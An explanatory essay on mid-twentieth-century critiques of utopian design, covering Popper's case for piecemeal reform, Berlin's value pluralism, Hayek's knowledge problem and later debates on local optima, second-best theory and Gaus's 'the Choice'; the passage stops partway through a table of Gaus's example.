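# Critiques of utopian design: Popper, Berlin, Hayek and their successors

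## What is a utopian design, and who objected to it?

Utopian design is the practice of working out what an ideal society would be and treating that picture as the aim of political action. Philosophers have done it since Plato, and it was common among socialists and anarchists in the nineteenth century. In the middle of the twentieth century a number of thinkers turned against it. The best known are the philosopher Karl Popper, the economist Friedrich Hayek and the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin. They held that designing an ideal society and then setting out to build it is the wrong way to go about politics, whichever society the designer has in mind. They gave quite different reasons for this, so a reader may reject one and still accept another.

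### What "utopian" can mean

People call at least three things utopian. The mildest is a picture of a better society, a broad idea of how people might live, with little detail about the institutions that would let them. Most political movements have one. Philosophers who do ideal theory also work with such pictures when they study what a fully just society would be like, whether or not anyone could reach it.

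A blueprint is a detailed description of the society that people are to build, usually with a plan for getting there. In *On Marxian Utopophobia*, the political theorist David Leopold says that a blueprint has more institutional detail than a "vision", and he takes his examples from the early socialists. Charles Fourier (1772–1837) wrote hour-by-hour work schedules for the members of his future community that varied with the time of year. Robert Owen (1771–1858) specified the divorce procedures of the coming rational society, including the cooling-off periods. Henri de Saint-Simon (1760–1825) drafted membership rules for a council that would control the naval budget.

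A blueprint for an ideal state can be harmless in a book, but it becomes a political programme when a government or movement adopts it as the aim that all its policy must serve. This is what Popper means by Utopianism in *Utopia and Violence*, an address he gave in Brussels in 1947. On the view he describes, political action is rational only once people have settled what the ideal state is, and every smaller aim is a step towards it.

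The critics mainly attack the programme. Popper says he has no quarrel with political ideals as such, and he thought an international court and police force quite practicable, though others had dismissed them as a dream. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he allows that the reformer he favours, who removes one evil at a time, may have a blueprint of society in mind and hope that mankind will one day reach perfection. Berlin took a similar view. In a passage quoted in a New York Review of Books review of his essays, he grants that nothing widens the sense of human possibility as utopias do, but warns that they can prove fatal as guides to conduct.

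Neither man kept entirely to that target, however. In the Brussels address Popper also claims that people know ideal goods only from dreams, and that nobody can discuss such goods, only proclaim them. If he is right, a picture of an ideal society is suspect even before anyone makes policy of it. (He may not have meant this so strictly, since earlier in the address he insists that argument can help people decide on their aims.) Berlin went further, holding that the idea of a society which realises all true values together is incoherent. Sidorsky (1992) distinguishes the view that people can conceive a perfect society but never attain it from the view that the description of such a society contradicts itself.

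Karl Marx (1818–1883) is hard to classify. He and Friedrich Engels wanted to replace capitalist society entirely and had a picture of what should follow, but they refused on principle to draw up a blueprint. Leopold notes that Marx called his own German communism "the most determined opponent of all utopianism". Engels thought it legitimate to predict that socialism would end the opposition between town and country, but utopian to prescribe how. A critic who objects only to blueprints therefore has no case against Marx. Popper saw this difficulty, and in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* he objects mainly to the attempt to remake society as a whole, which he finds in both Plato and Marx. The two objections usually apply to the same people, but not always. A reformer could work towards a complete blueprint one institution at a time, and a revolutionary could overturn a whole society without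 a blueprint.

### Plato, More and the Russian Revolution

People were designing ideal societies long before the word "utopia" existed. Thomas More, the English statesman and humanist, coined it for his dialogue *Utopia* (1516) as a pun on the Greek for "no place" (*ou-topos*) and "good place" (*eu-topos*). His island has a simple form of communism, free health care and short working hours. It also has slavery, and citizens who travel to another district without permission twice in a row are enslaved for life. According to *Utopia, or What is Left of the Future?*, an essay on the history of the idea, scholars have never settled whether More meant the island as a proposal, a satire or an entertainment.

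Some people tried to live by such ideas. In England, around 1649, Gerrard Winstanley's Diggers set up colonies on vacant land in Surrey, Kent and Northamptonshire and shared their food with anyone who came to work, until local landowners hired armed men to drive them off. But according to *Utopia, or What is Left of the Future?*, utopian politics entered the mainstream only with the French Revolution. Many observers concluded from the Revolution that the laws and ranks they had taken for granted were the result of human decisions and could be changed.

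The Russian Revolution of 1917 was the next attempt on that scale, and two novels give an idea of how quickly hopes for it changed. Alexander Bogdanov, who founded the Bolshevik Party with Lenin, published *Red Star* in 1908. Its hero visits Mars and finds enlightened communists with no classes and plenty of leisure. Yevgeny Zamyatin, a former Bolshevik, expressed disappointment with the revolution in *We*, which he finished in 1921. Its characters have numbers for names and live by a timetable that covers even sex. Soviet censors banned the novel, but an English translation was published abroad in 1924, two decades before Popper and Hayek published their best-known attacks on planning.

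The critics' standard target was Plato's *Republic*, from the fourth century BC, which describes a city where philosophers rule, each class keeps to its place and nothing important changes. Popper gave particular weight to a passage in which the philosophers treat the city as a canvas and wipe it clean before they start, by sending everyone over ten into the country and keeping the children to educate. He took this for a serious programme and called it totalitarian. Totalitarianism is rule that seeks to control all of social life in the name of one official doctrine; Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union are the usual examples.

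Popper's reading of Plato caused a scandal. Classicists replied that he had ignored the historical setting, relied on slanted translations and missed the irony, and they exposed errors in his scholarship, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. The errors weaken his history of philosophy more than his case against utopian programmes, because a plan to remake society from scratch is open to the same objections whether or not Plato meant it. Berlin used Plato's name more loosely, with "Platonic ideal" as his term for the belief that every genuine question has one true answer and that all the true answers fit together.

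### Three critics who left home

Popper (1902–1994), who came from Vienna and is best known for his philosophy of science, wrote *The Poverty of Historicism* (1944; as a book, 1957) and *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) while teaching in New Zealand. He later became a professor at the London School of Economics. Hayek (1899–1992), also from Vienna, taught in London, Chicago and Freiburg and won a Nobel Prize in 1974. He published *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), the article "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) and *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960). Berlin (1909–1997) came from a Russian Jewish family in Riga, saw both revolutions of 1917 as a boy in Petrograd, and emigrated to Britain in 1921. He spent most of his career at Oxford, where he delivered *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) and wrote the essays in *The Crooked Timber of Humanity* (1990).

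The word "exile" fits Popper better than Hayek, who moved to London for a university post in 1931, two years before Hitler took power in Germany. The rise of fascism, in Austria and elsewhere, and then the war prompted Popper to write his two political books, which he called his "war effort". He had little to say against the Soviet Union at that stage, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he at first thought totalitarianism existed only on the right. *The Open Society and Its Enemies* is a little more mixed. It blames the early Bolshevik policy of "war communism" for an economic breakdown, but praises Lenin's New Economic Policy, which brought back money and markets, as step-by-step reform. By 1957 Popper had made up his mind, and he dedicated *The Poverty of Historicism* to the victims of fascist and communist belief in "Inexorable Laws of Historical Destiny". Historicism,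 in his sense, is the belief that history follows laws that can be used to predict its future.

Hayek addressed people who were nothing like Nazis or Bolsheviks. He dedicated *The Road to Serfdom* to "socialists of all parties", which the biographical essay *The Worst on Top* describes as a gesture of good will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin*, Berlin's opposition to communism grew stronger during four months in the Soviet Union in 1945–46, when he met the poets Anna Akhmatova and Boris Pasternak and saw how the regime treated writers.

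### Four families of objection

The arguments of these three men, and of those who came before and after them, fall into four families.

The knowledge objection is that the designer cannot know enough. Popper thought that the factual knowledge a blueprint requires did not exist, because nobody had experience of rebuilding a whole society. Hayek's version, the knowledge problem, is that the facts needed to coordinate a society are scattered among its members, and no single mind can gather them.

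The value-conflict objection would remain even if the designer knew all the facts. Berlin was a value pluralist, who believed there are several ultimate values, such as liberty and equality, that can clash and do not reduce to one. If so, every design gives up something of real worth, and further research will not remove the loss.

The coercion objection is about the process of building an ideal society. The work may take longer than a lifetime, people disagree about what the society should be, and the builders believe it is worth any sacrifice. Popper and Berlin both argued that in those conditions even kindly builders come to think force is justified. This argument is about what a way of thinking leads people to accept. Historians need a different kind of evidence to settle whether utopian ideas in fact caused the mass killings of the twentieth century.

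The inherited-practice objection is the oldest of the four in its modern form. Edmund Burke (1729–1797) made it against the French revolutionaries in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), and the English philosopher Michael Oakeshott (1901–1990) returned to it in *Rationalism in Politics* (1962). They argued that laws and customs which have lasted hold much knowledge that nobody has written down, and that a designer who starts afresh throws it away. Hayek partly shares this objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* treats the theme of his life's work as spontaneous order, a pattern, such as a language or a market, that arises from many people's actions without anyone having designed it.

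A person can consistently accept any one of these objections and reject another. Leopold shows, for example, that Marx and Engels thought detailed plans of the socialist future were impossible, which is a form of the knowledge objection. But they rejected the value-conflict objection, since they expected history to end in a society free of its old contradictions. A utilitarian who thinks happiness is the only ultimate value could also reject the value-conflict objection, yet hold that no ministry will ever know enough to maximise happiness.

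Popper made the knowledge and coercion objections as forcefully as anyone, but he did not share Burke's deference to institutions that have lasted. He wanted citizens to see their institutions as human designs that they could criticize and repair. These views are consistent, because someone who doubts that planners know much can equally doubt that tradition contains much knowledge.

So answering one objection may not answer the others. Better information would weaken the knowledge objection but would not resolve the conflict of values that Berlin described. The Diggers forced nobody to join them, so the coercion objection hardly applies to their colonies, but they could still have been wrong about how to run a country without wages or private land.

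All these critics had human planners in mind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do, and superintelligence would be AI that far exceeds the most capable people in all domains. Some people are planning for the world after AGI, and it is an open question which of the four objections, if any, still hold against their plans.

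## Why did Popper prefer piecemeal reform to a blueprint?

Popper called his alternative piecemeal engineering, which meant reforming one institution or removing one evil at a time and correcting course from the results. He had two main reasons. The first, the subject of *Utopia and Violence*, was that people who work towards an ideal state end up using force to keep everyone to the same ideal. The second, which comes mostly from *The Poverty of Historicism* and chapter 9 of *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, was that these people cannot find out whether what they are doing works.

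### From a rational plan to violence

Popper begins the Brussels address by defining a reasonable person as someone who would rather fail to convince another man by argument than succeed by force or propaganda, and who accepts that he himself may be wrong. Popper admits that he cannot prove this attitude correct and that he holds it because he hates violence. He addresses his case against Utopianism to people who share that hatred.

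1. An action is rational only in relation to some end, and it is rational if it makes the best use of the available means to that end.
2. Rational politics therefore seems to need an ultimate end, a picture of the ideal state, before anyone can choose the smaller aims that lead to it.
3. Science cannot settle what the ultimate end should be. No amount of physics will tell a scientist whether it is right to build a plough or an atomic bomb.
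4. People will therefore disagree about the ideal state, and argument will not always remove the disagreement. Rival ideals then behave like rival religions, because each party thinks it cannot act rationally until everyone has settled on one aim.
5. The road to the ideal is long, and the early steps make sense only if the aim stays the same to the end.
6. But rebuilding a society is a time of upheaval, when people are likely to change their minds about what they want.
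7. The builders must therefore suppress dissent, and as far as possible the memory of rival ideals, or else watch the plan fall apart.

Popper agrees that people judge an action by its aim, but he denies that the aim must be a final state of society. A health minister who wants fewer deaths from tuberculosis can choose sensibly between a vaccine and a sanatorium without any opinion about the ideal society.

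The later steps of a blueprint put the Utopian in a dilemma. If she is also a good democrat and puts her blueprint to the vote every five years, she crushes no opponents. Popper would reply that she has given up what made the blueprint seem rational, since the voters may change the aim, the steps already taken may lead away from the new one, and the country may keep changing direction without getting closer to any ideal. This is a fair point, but its force depends on how much the successive ideals have in common. Schools, roads and honest courts are useful for almost any ideal, so a change of aim need not waste them, and the democrat's plan could survive many elections.

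Popper also uses "violence" broadly. When he says that only violence can keep the aim fixed, he includes propaganda and the suppression of criticism. It is quite plausible that a government with a fifty-year plan will be tempted to use propaganda, but the seven steps alone do not show that it will start shooting people.

### What a planner can find out

Popper had already worked out the other half of his case in a 1940 lecture, *Ideal and Reality in Society*, which leontrolski (2022) reprints in the blog post *Karl Popper on rewrites*. Parts of it reappear almost word for word in *The Open Society*. His examples of piecemeal reform there include a new kind of insurance, and unemployment insurance is a good test of his argument.

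Suppose a government sets up its first unemployment scheme, which pays people who lose their jobs half their former wage for six months and is funded by a levy on employers. In the same year, another government decides to rebuild its whole economy by taking over the factories, merging the farms, abolishing private trade and having a ministry set every price.

Before it starts, the first government has to guess how many people will claim and whether the payments will make them slower to look for work. It can study trades that already insure their members. If it is still unsure, it can begin with one industry, and until then it can drop the idea without much harm. The second government has to guess how millions of people will behave under rules none of them has lived under. A trial in one isolated village would not help it much, because it would not show how the rules work under normal social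 conditions. The Diggers' colonies would have been poor evidence for the same reason. Popper agrees with the Utopians that isolated trials reveal little, but he thinks they draw the wrong conclusion. They assume that an experiment has to remake a whole society, even a tiny one, when they could change one institution in an ordinary society and see how it fits with the rest.

A year later, both countries have a problem. In the first, building firms lay off their workers every winter and rehire them in spring, because the fund now supports the workers in between. Officials can see this in the claims, since little else in the economy has changed. The second country has too little bread. The cause might be the merged farms, the official price, the loss of the traders who used to move the grain, or the new managers. All of these changed in the same year, so the ministry cannot work out which is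 to blame by comparing that year with the one before.

The first government can charge a higher levy to firms that lay off more people, and by next winter it will know whether that helped. Even a modest reform like this is easier to adjust than to abolish, because families will have come to rely on the payments. The second government can hardly go back at all. The traders have left or found other work, and giving the farms back would be another reconstruction with unknown effects. It will probably deal with problems as they arise, by raising a price or sending inspectors. Popper expected this, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his term for it from *The Poverty of Historicism*, "unplanned planning". He also expected that when people failed to behave as the plan required, the planners would try to mould them to fit the new society, despite having promised a society fit for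 people to live in.

Piecemeal reform also makes it easier for a government to hear complaints. An employer who dislikes a new levy can say so, and the minister loses little by admitting a mistake. Popper argued that a plan for the whole of society needs strong central rule by a few people and inconveniences many others for a long time. The planner therefore has to ignore many complaints, and he silences reasonable ones along with the unreasonable. Even a kindly dictator then cannot tell whether his measures work as he intended. People who have made large sacrifices for a blueprint, or whose careers depend on it, also become reluctant to hear that it has failed.

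Part of this argument applies more to dictatorship than to planning. An elected government with a free press could take over several industries in one year and still hear about problems from the people who worked there. But it would have the same trouble with bread as the second country, because people who are free to report a problem may still not know which of the many changes caused it.

Popper argues that mechanical engineers can design complicated machines as a whole, and even the factories that make them, because they and their predecessors have already made all kinds of mistakes on a small scale. A new engine comes out of many small improvements to older ones, and even then a sensible manufacturer builds a model first. This is his answer to a good objection, that social engineers should be able to design a society as a whole in the same way. It makes his position less absolute than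 it sounds. In 1940 he said that planners lacked the knowledge "at present". By his own analogy, people could redesign a whole set of institutions if many small reforms had taught them how those institutions work together.

### Why nobody can forecast a society

A blueprint that takes thirty years to carry out also depends on a forecast, and *The Poverty of Historicism* argues that nobody can predict the future of society. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes the argument, what people know affects what happens in society, and nobody can predict what people will come to know, because anyone who could would know it already.

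Popper was arguing against historicism, which holds that history follows laws. He accepted that some social laws hold within a particular system, as supply and demand do in a market economy. He also accepted that trends exist, such as growing wealth, but a trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. Astronomers can forecast far ahead because the solar system is isolated and repeats its motions, unlike any society.

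The argument rules out less than Popper claimed. A person can be fairly sure that medicine will improve without knowing what the discoveries will be, and some features of a society may hardly depend on discoveries. The argument works best against long, detailed plans. A planner in 1900 who fixed the number of stables a city would need in 1930 would have been wrong however carefully he counted the horses. The insurance scheme also needs forecasts, but only for a year or two ahead, and the minister can revise them.

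It also does not directly apply to a Utopian who wants to build but predicts nothing. Popper admitted that the alliance between historicism and utopian engineering was "somewhat strange", since a person who thinks that laws fix the future has no reason to plan it. He thought the two went together in practice because both treat society as a single whole and tend to look forward to an end of all conflict.

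### Are evils easier to agree on?

In *Utopia and Violence*, Popper argues that acceptable reforms aim to remove concrete evils, whereas Utopian ones aim to realize abstract goods. He suggests fighting poverty by guaranteeing everyone a minimum income, and disease by building hospitals and medical schools. He thinks governments should leave happiness to people's private efforts.

Popper had a moral reason for preferring piecemeal reform. He thought that suffering calls directly for help, and that there is no similar call to make a contented person happier. He also denied that one person's pleasure can outweigh another's pain. It follows that a government may not make one generation miserable for the sake of later ones, however many or however happy they will be. He added that if this were allowed, each later generation would in turn be sacrificed to the next.

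Popper's practical reason was that people agree on evils more readily than on ideals. People who are poor or out of work can tell others what it is like, but nobody can report on the ideal society because nobody has lived in it. In the 1940 lecture he says that the fortunate can hardly deny that they would not like to change places with those who are worse off.

Popper's claim that people agree more easily about evils than about ideals seems right for famine or cholera. It is less clear for some other evils on his list, such as national oppression, which the accused nation usually sees differently. People can also agree that two things are evils and disagree about which comes first. The lecture makes a much bolder claim when it says that people will also find it easier to agree on "the means of combating them". Two people who both hate unemployment can disagree about whether insurance relieves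 it or prolongs it.

A 1948 review of *The Open Society* in Partisan Review points out that Lenin and Trotsky also argued from concrete evils. They said that poverty, insecurity and unemployment keep returning under capitalism and that war is endemic to it. When critics complained of the harm done by revolution, they pointed to the millions who had died in the First World War. The reviewer does not think the argument sound as it stands, but objects that Popper dismissed it as "oracular pretence" without weighing it. Popper needed his argument about knowledge to answer it, because both sides agree that a world war is an evil and disagree about whether anyone can know that a revolution would prevent the next one.

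Cornelissen (2014), in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*, finds a further difficulty in Popper's strict separation of facts from decisions. On Popper's view, no fact about unemployment proves that anyone ought to reduce it. The piecemeal engineer advises on means, and the citizens choose the ends. But then the complaint against Utopian ideals, that science cannot choose between ends, applies equally to the aim of reducing misery. Cornelissen concludes that Popper needs an idea of rational argument that covers ends, and that his theory of knowledge does not allow for one.

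Popper thought that people can argue usefully about ends, so he would probably have accepted the first half of that. The remaining difference is one of degree. More people will agree that a famine is bad than that Plato's city is good, and their agreement will last longer. This claim is weaker than Popper's, but it may be enough for a democratic politician.

### Smart's world-exploder

Negative utilitarianism is the view that reducing suffering comes before increasing happiness. In its strict form, which Simon Knutsson takes as his definition, it is a moral theory whose only instruction is to minimise suffering. In *Negative utilitarianism*, a two-page note in the journal *Mind*, R. N. Smart (1958) argued against the strict form with the example of a ruler who can kill everyone on earth instantly and painlessly. Doing so would end the suffering from illness, grief and other causes that would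 otherwise continue for as long as there are people. A strict negative utilitarian seems bound to say that this "benevolent world-exploder" would be right to kill everyone, but most people would call him wicked. According to Knutsson, the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had used the same argument in 1955 against a view of his own.

Popper had other principles besides reducing suffering, including tolerance towards the tolerant and resistance to tyranny. R. N. Smart knew this, but argued that if ending suffering really matters most, a person who takes it seriously ought to override them. His brother, J. J. C. Smart, thought a charitable reader should not take Popper for a strict negative utilitarian. J. J. C. Smart (1989) suggests treating the relief of misery as a rule of thumb for public policy. An ordinary utilitarian, who counts happiness as well as suffering, can accept this rule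 because misery is often the more urgent problem, but has no reason to destroy the world to end suffering.

The modest version fits most of what Popper wrote. He called misery the most urgent problem "of a rational public policy", and in the same address he demanded that everyone have the right to arrange his own life, a right the world-exploder would violate. But a reader who adopts this version has to drop Popper's claim that pleasure can never outweigh pain, because that claim is not a rule of thumb.

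Popper could also have objected to the world-exploder's method. The world-exploder changes everything at once to reach a final state, consults nobody and can never correct a mistake. Piecemeal engineering forbids this even when the purpose is to remove an evil. Popper's rule about method therefore does not follow from his rule about aims, and his politics requires both.

### Size, reversibility or aim?

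Some of the reforms Popper recommended are so large that it is not obvious what separates them from a blueprint. A minimum income for everybody would change how many families live, and an international court with its own police would limit what every government can do. He also wanted the state to protect the economically weak from the strong, although the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in later editions of *The Open Society* he grew warier of direct intervention and preferred to adjust the legal framework.

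Piecemeal reform can affect any number of people. According to the 1940 lecture, a new tax affects all of society without remodelling it. Popper's usual limit is on the number of institutions a government changes at one time, but this limit is not firm. According to Knowt's *Popper 1944*, a set of student notes on *The Poverty of Historicism*, he let piecemeal reform extend to the constitution and perhaps to the class structure, and said that it differs from holistic reform in its caution and its readiness for surprises.

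Reversibility fits Popper's examples better. He says that when a plan for a single institution goes wrong, the damage is not very great and readjustment not very difficult. The international police force fits less well, because a force strong enough to stop a great power from invading its neighbour could also resist people who wanted to disband it. Popper hardly discusses this problem, and in 1940, with Europe at war, he said that setting up institutions against armed aggression was "not even a very difficult problem".

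In his recipe, Popper distinguishes piecemeal reform from Utopian design by their aims, and this is the easiest of the three tests to get round. His own list of urgent tasks includes equalizing opportunities, which sounds about as abstract as most Utopian ideals. A revolutionary can also describe his entire programme as the removal of exploitation.

Most of Popper's writing fits the view that a reform is acceptable if people can discover that it is going wrong and change it while it is under way. This usually means altering few institutions at once, and it requires that people be free to complain. A concrete aim helps because people can check progress towards it. For example, they can count the poor before and after a minimum income is introduced, but they have no similar way to measure progress towards perfect justice. On this reading, the minimum income passes the test fairly easily, and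 Popper was too confident about the police force.

### Marcuse's review

The most hostile of these critics was the philosopher Herbert Marcuse (1959), who reviewed *The Poverty of Historicism* in *Notes on the Problem of Historical Laws*. He complained, among other things, that Popper had invented his opponent. Popper openly said he had constructed arguments for historicism that no historicist had put forward, to have a position worth attacking, and Marcuse often could not tell who was supposed to hold it. Marx had only briefly outlined the first institutions socialism would need and had never called the result an ideal society, so Marcuse thought it absurd to ally him with Plato. Partisan Review had made a similar objection in 1948, that Popper used the word "historicism" both for Plato, who placed the events of ordinary history outside reality, and for Marx, who tried to study them scientifically.

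A critic may improve an opponent's argument before attacking it, but Popper cannot blame Marx for the improved version. Like the classicists' complaints about Plato, this objection mainly damages Popper's history rather than his case for piecemeal reform. A government that tried to change everything in one year would still not know which change had caused a bread shortage.

Marcuse also denied that a belief in historical destiny explains terror. He says rulers have often used such beliefs to justify killing, but when the real causes of terror are present, any philosophy of history will serve as a justification. He also faults the gradual, pluralist politics that Popper favoured, because it has failed to prevent violence and has met violence with violence in good conscience. Popper would not have denied that it meets violence with violence. In *Utopia and Violence* he says that nobody can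 reason with a man who prefers shooting to argument, and he insists on the difference between attack and defence. Marcuse's objection about the causes of terror is stronger, because Popper's seven steps are not historical evidence.

Marcuse's last objection is to piecemeal reform itself. He thought that in modern industrial societies the line between war and peace, or between truth and propaganda, was disappearing. He called such tendencies "afflictions of the whole", because they start from the basic institutions and spread into every part of life. In his view, they had appeared in democracies under gradual reform, without a Utopian philosophy causing them. He concluded that a critic had to look at the society as a whole, and that the remedy might have to be structural change.

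Popper could answer that a person may see what is wrong with a whole society and still not know how to change all of it at once without the mistakes he described. But Marcuse's point does not depend on having such a plan. If institutions hold one another in place, a change to one may be undone by the others. A society might even be stuck at a local optimum, where every small change makes things worse although a larger one could make them better.

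## Can step-by-step reform get stuck?

Suppose farmers in a country cannot borrow because banks have no security for a loan. Three reforms together would change this: a public register of land ownership, courts that enforce debts, and a law that lets banks lend against land. The country now scores 5 on some measure of how well its people live. Each reform lowers the score by 1 point and has no benefit without the other two, so any single reform lowers the score to 4 and any two lower it to 3. All three lower it by 3 points but also let farmers borrow, which adds 7 points and brings the score to 9.

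A government that accepts only improvements can get stuck at a local optimum, where each reform on its own makes the country worse off even if a better arrangement exists. It may open a land register, find that the country is slightly worse off, and close it again. It will then do the same with reforms to the courts and the banking law.

The government could attempt all three reforms at once. Suppose they work with probability p, and that otherwise the government has paid for all three and the farmers still cannot borrow, which leaves the country at 2. The average result is 9p + 2(1 − p), which beats staying at 5 only when p is greater than 3/7, or about 43 per cent. A government that shares Popper's special concern with suffering would want better odds, because it would mind the fall to 2 more than it valued the rise to 9.

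The government could also carry out the reforms one after another and accept a temporary loss. Suppose it can tell from the register alone whether the package will work, because farmers either sign up or refuse. If they refuse, the government can stop at 4 instead of ending up with 2, so the attempt is worth making whenever p is above 1/5. Step-by-step reform therefore gets stuck when the government insists that every step bring an improvement, not merely because it changes one institution at a time.

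### Peaks and valleys

The problem can be pictured as a landscape in which each point is a complete social arrangement, neighbouring points differ in one institution, and height is how just or good the society is. Local optima are peaks, and the ideal society is the highest peak. In *We can work it out*, the philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander (2024) traces this picture to the biologist Sewall Wright, who applied it to genes in 1932, with an organism's fitness as the height.

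The biologist Stuart Kauffman later devised a mathematical version, the NK model. It has N parts, each in one of two states, so there are 2^N possible arrangements. The parts could be institutions that a government either has or has not reformed. K is the number of other parts that affect what each part contributes. The height of an arrangement is the sum of its parts' contributions. The modeller draws each part's contribution at random for every combination of its own state and the states of the K parts that affect it.

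If K is 0, each reform has the same effect whatever else a society does, so there is a single peak, and a government can reach it by making improvements in any order. Raising K makes the surface more rugged, with more peaks below the highest one, because changing one institution alters what others contribute. At the maximum, where K is N − 1, a single change leads to an arrangement whose height is unrelated to the old one's. Hwang, Schmiegelt and colleagues (2017) explain in *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes* that any given point is then a peak with probability 1/(N + 1), because it has to be higher than all N of its neighbours. Ten institutions allow 1,024 arrangements, of which about 93 would be peaks on average. The farm example, with N = 3 and K = 2, has two peaks, at 5 and 9.

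Nobody knows what K is for a society. Even for genes, according to Hwang and colleagues, the fully random version is more rugged than the landscapes biologists have measured. They also note that the landscape has a single peak if other parts affect only how much good a reform does and never make it harmful. Libraries do more good in a country with schools, but they do some good without them, so a government can build either first. To show that a society can get stuck, one has to find reforms that help in one setting and do harm in another.

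The social scientist Scott Page gives an example in the *Symposium on Gerald Gaus's The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2018). Suppose that in the ideal university, professors vote on who teaches each class, and students get places by fixed rules. At present, administrators assign the teachers, and students bid for places. The administrators learn from the bids which classes students want, so they assign teachers fairly well, and a vote among the professors might do worse. If students stopped bidding, the administrators would lose this information, and a vote would become the better method. Either change alone would probably make the university worse.

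### Alexander's third option

Alexander thinks Popper offered a false choice between reforming one institution and rebuilding the whole of society. He agrees with Popper that nobody knows enough to rebuild a whole society. But he argues that some problems are linked, so that solving one makes the others better or worse, and that a government can deal with these together while leaving the rest of society alone. He calls this "multifaceted" social engineering. His examples are Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal in the 1930s and the reforms of Clement Attlee's government in Britain after the Second World War. Both men had a picture of the society they wanted but did not plan it in every detail.

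Alexander also considers a generous reading of piecemeal reform, in which a government may adjust several policies slightly at once as long as matters improve overall. He thinks even this usually ends on a peak far below the highest. Multifaceted reform can get further because it allows a period of decline for an expected benefit at the end.

Popper might have accepted much of this, since he let piecemeal reform extend as far as the constitution. The harder disagreement is about the period of decline. Popper's reformer learns from results, and a fall from 5 to 4 looks the same whether the land register is the first third of a good package or a mistake. A planner whose country has run out of bread can also claim that things must get worse before they get better. The best protection is probably for the government to announce beforehand what each stage should achieve, such as how many farmers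 will have registered after a year, and to stop if that does not happen.

The New Deal and Attlee's reforms do not settle whether societies really get stuck, because Alexander offers them as illustrations and does not try to show that their parts would have failed separately. He is more persuasive about timing. Both programmes followed a crisis, and he thinks the crisis changed what people stood to gain or lose so much that they were willing to back sweeping change. The farm example shows how this could happen. Suppose a depression brings that country down to 3, but the full package would still lead to 9 if it worked and to 2 if it failed. The package is then worth trying whenever its chance of success is above 1/7.

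### The theory of the second best

The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster described a similar difficulty in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956). They proved that if an economy cannot meet one of the conditions for the best possible outcome, meeting all the others is generally no longer the best policy.

Suppose a factory is both a monopoly and a polluter. When Q thousand tonnes of the product are on sale, the price is 10 − Q pounds per tonne. Each tonne costs £4 to make and does £2 of damage to people nearby. In the ideal economy, the factory would have competitors, and every producer would pay a tax of £2 a tonne to cover the damage. The net benefit below is the product's value to buyers minus the production cost and the damage.

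| Arrangement | Output (thousand tonnes) | Net benefit (£ thousand) |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, no tax (the present) | 3 | 7.5 |
| Competition, no tax | 6 | 6 |
| Monopoly with the tax | 2 | 6 |
| Competition with the tax (the ideal) | 4 | 8 |

A monopolist keeps output low to raise the price, which also keeps pollution low. Introducing competition alone therefore brings too much pollution, while a pollution tax alone reduces an output that was already too small. Both reforms are part of the ideal, but either one alone does harm, so this small economy is also at a local optimum.

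The result is a problem for gradualists because a government that removes one evil, here the monopoly, can leave people worse off while another evil remains. It is also a problem for idealists, because a society can get worse as it moves closer to the ideal. Idealists who cannot carry out their whole design therefore have no reason to expect that carrying out part of it will bring a proportional share of the benefits.

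But Lipsey and Lancaster showed only that partial reform may do harm, and often it does not. If each tonne did less than £1.50 of damage, breaking up the monopoly would be an improvement on its own. A government has to find out which case it is in, and this slightly favours the gradualist, who already plans to look at the results.

### Does a reformer need to know the ideal?

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that reformers do not need a picture of the highest peak, even if small improvements can lead them to the wrong one. The political theorist David Wiens sets out Sen's argument in *The Tyranny of a Metaphor* (2017). People can tell that Mont Blanc is higher than Ben Nevis without knowing about Everest, and Sen thought they can likewise judge that one society is more just than another without knowing what a perfectly just one would be like. Knowing the ideal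 would not be enough either. Societies can fall short in liberty, equality, welfare or security, and a description of a society that falls short in none of them does not show how much of one is worth giving up for another.

The philosopher A. John Simmons replied in 2010 that reform in an unjust society should eventually lead to perfect justice, not just improve on the present. He argued that reformers need to know what perfect justice is, because if they only compare the available options, they may make changes that bring it no closer, or stop at a society that is better than the nearest alternatives but not the best possible.

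The farm example supports Sen more than it seems to. The government does need to look beyond the nearest options, but it only needs to know that all three reforms together would score 9, which is the kind of comparison Sen had in mind. It doesn't need to know whether 9 is the best possible score. Simmons could answer that pursuing the 9 might make a score of 20 harder to reach, for instance because the banks would become powerful enough to block later reforms. That is a fair worry, but it can guide a government only if somebody knows about the arrangement that would score 20.

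### Gaus and "the Choice"

In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), Gaus asked what the landscape would have to be like for Simmons to be right. On a landscape with one peak, like Mount Fuji, a reformer only has to keep climbing, and Sen is right. At the other extreme, nearly identical societies can differ greatly in justice, so a reformer needs exact knowledge of every step and the ideal is little help. As Wiens explains, a reformer needs the ideal for guidance only on a moderately rugged landscape, where he can judge the next step well but climbing may take him to the wrong peak.

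Gaus doubted that people could know where the ideal is on such a landscape. They can judge a society much like their own fairly well, but they have little idea how a very different one would work. In his reply to the symposium, he says that for the most part people can assign useful probabilities only to arrangements near their own. If so, a government with a distant ideal cannot use the 3/7 rule, because it does not know p.

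People therefore face what Gaus calls "the Choice" between taking fairly certain local gains and pursuing an ideal that may turn out to be a mistake. He illustrates it with a society that must decide how to run public goods, private goods, incomes and employment. It can use the market, a bureaucracy or a democratic vote for each, which gives 81 combinations. An imaginary socialist scores four of these combinations for justice.

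| Arrangement | Public goods | Private goods | Incomes | Employment | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Bureaucracy | Market | Market | Market | 50 |
| Vote on public goods | Vote | Market | Market | Market | 40 |
| Officials set incomes | Bureaucracy | Market | Bureaucracy | Market | 60 |
| Ideal | Vote | Market | Vote | Vote | 100 |

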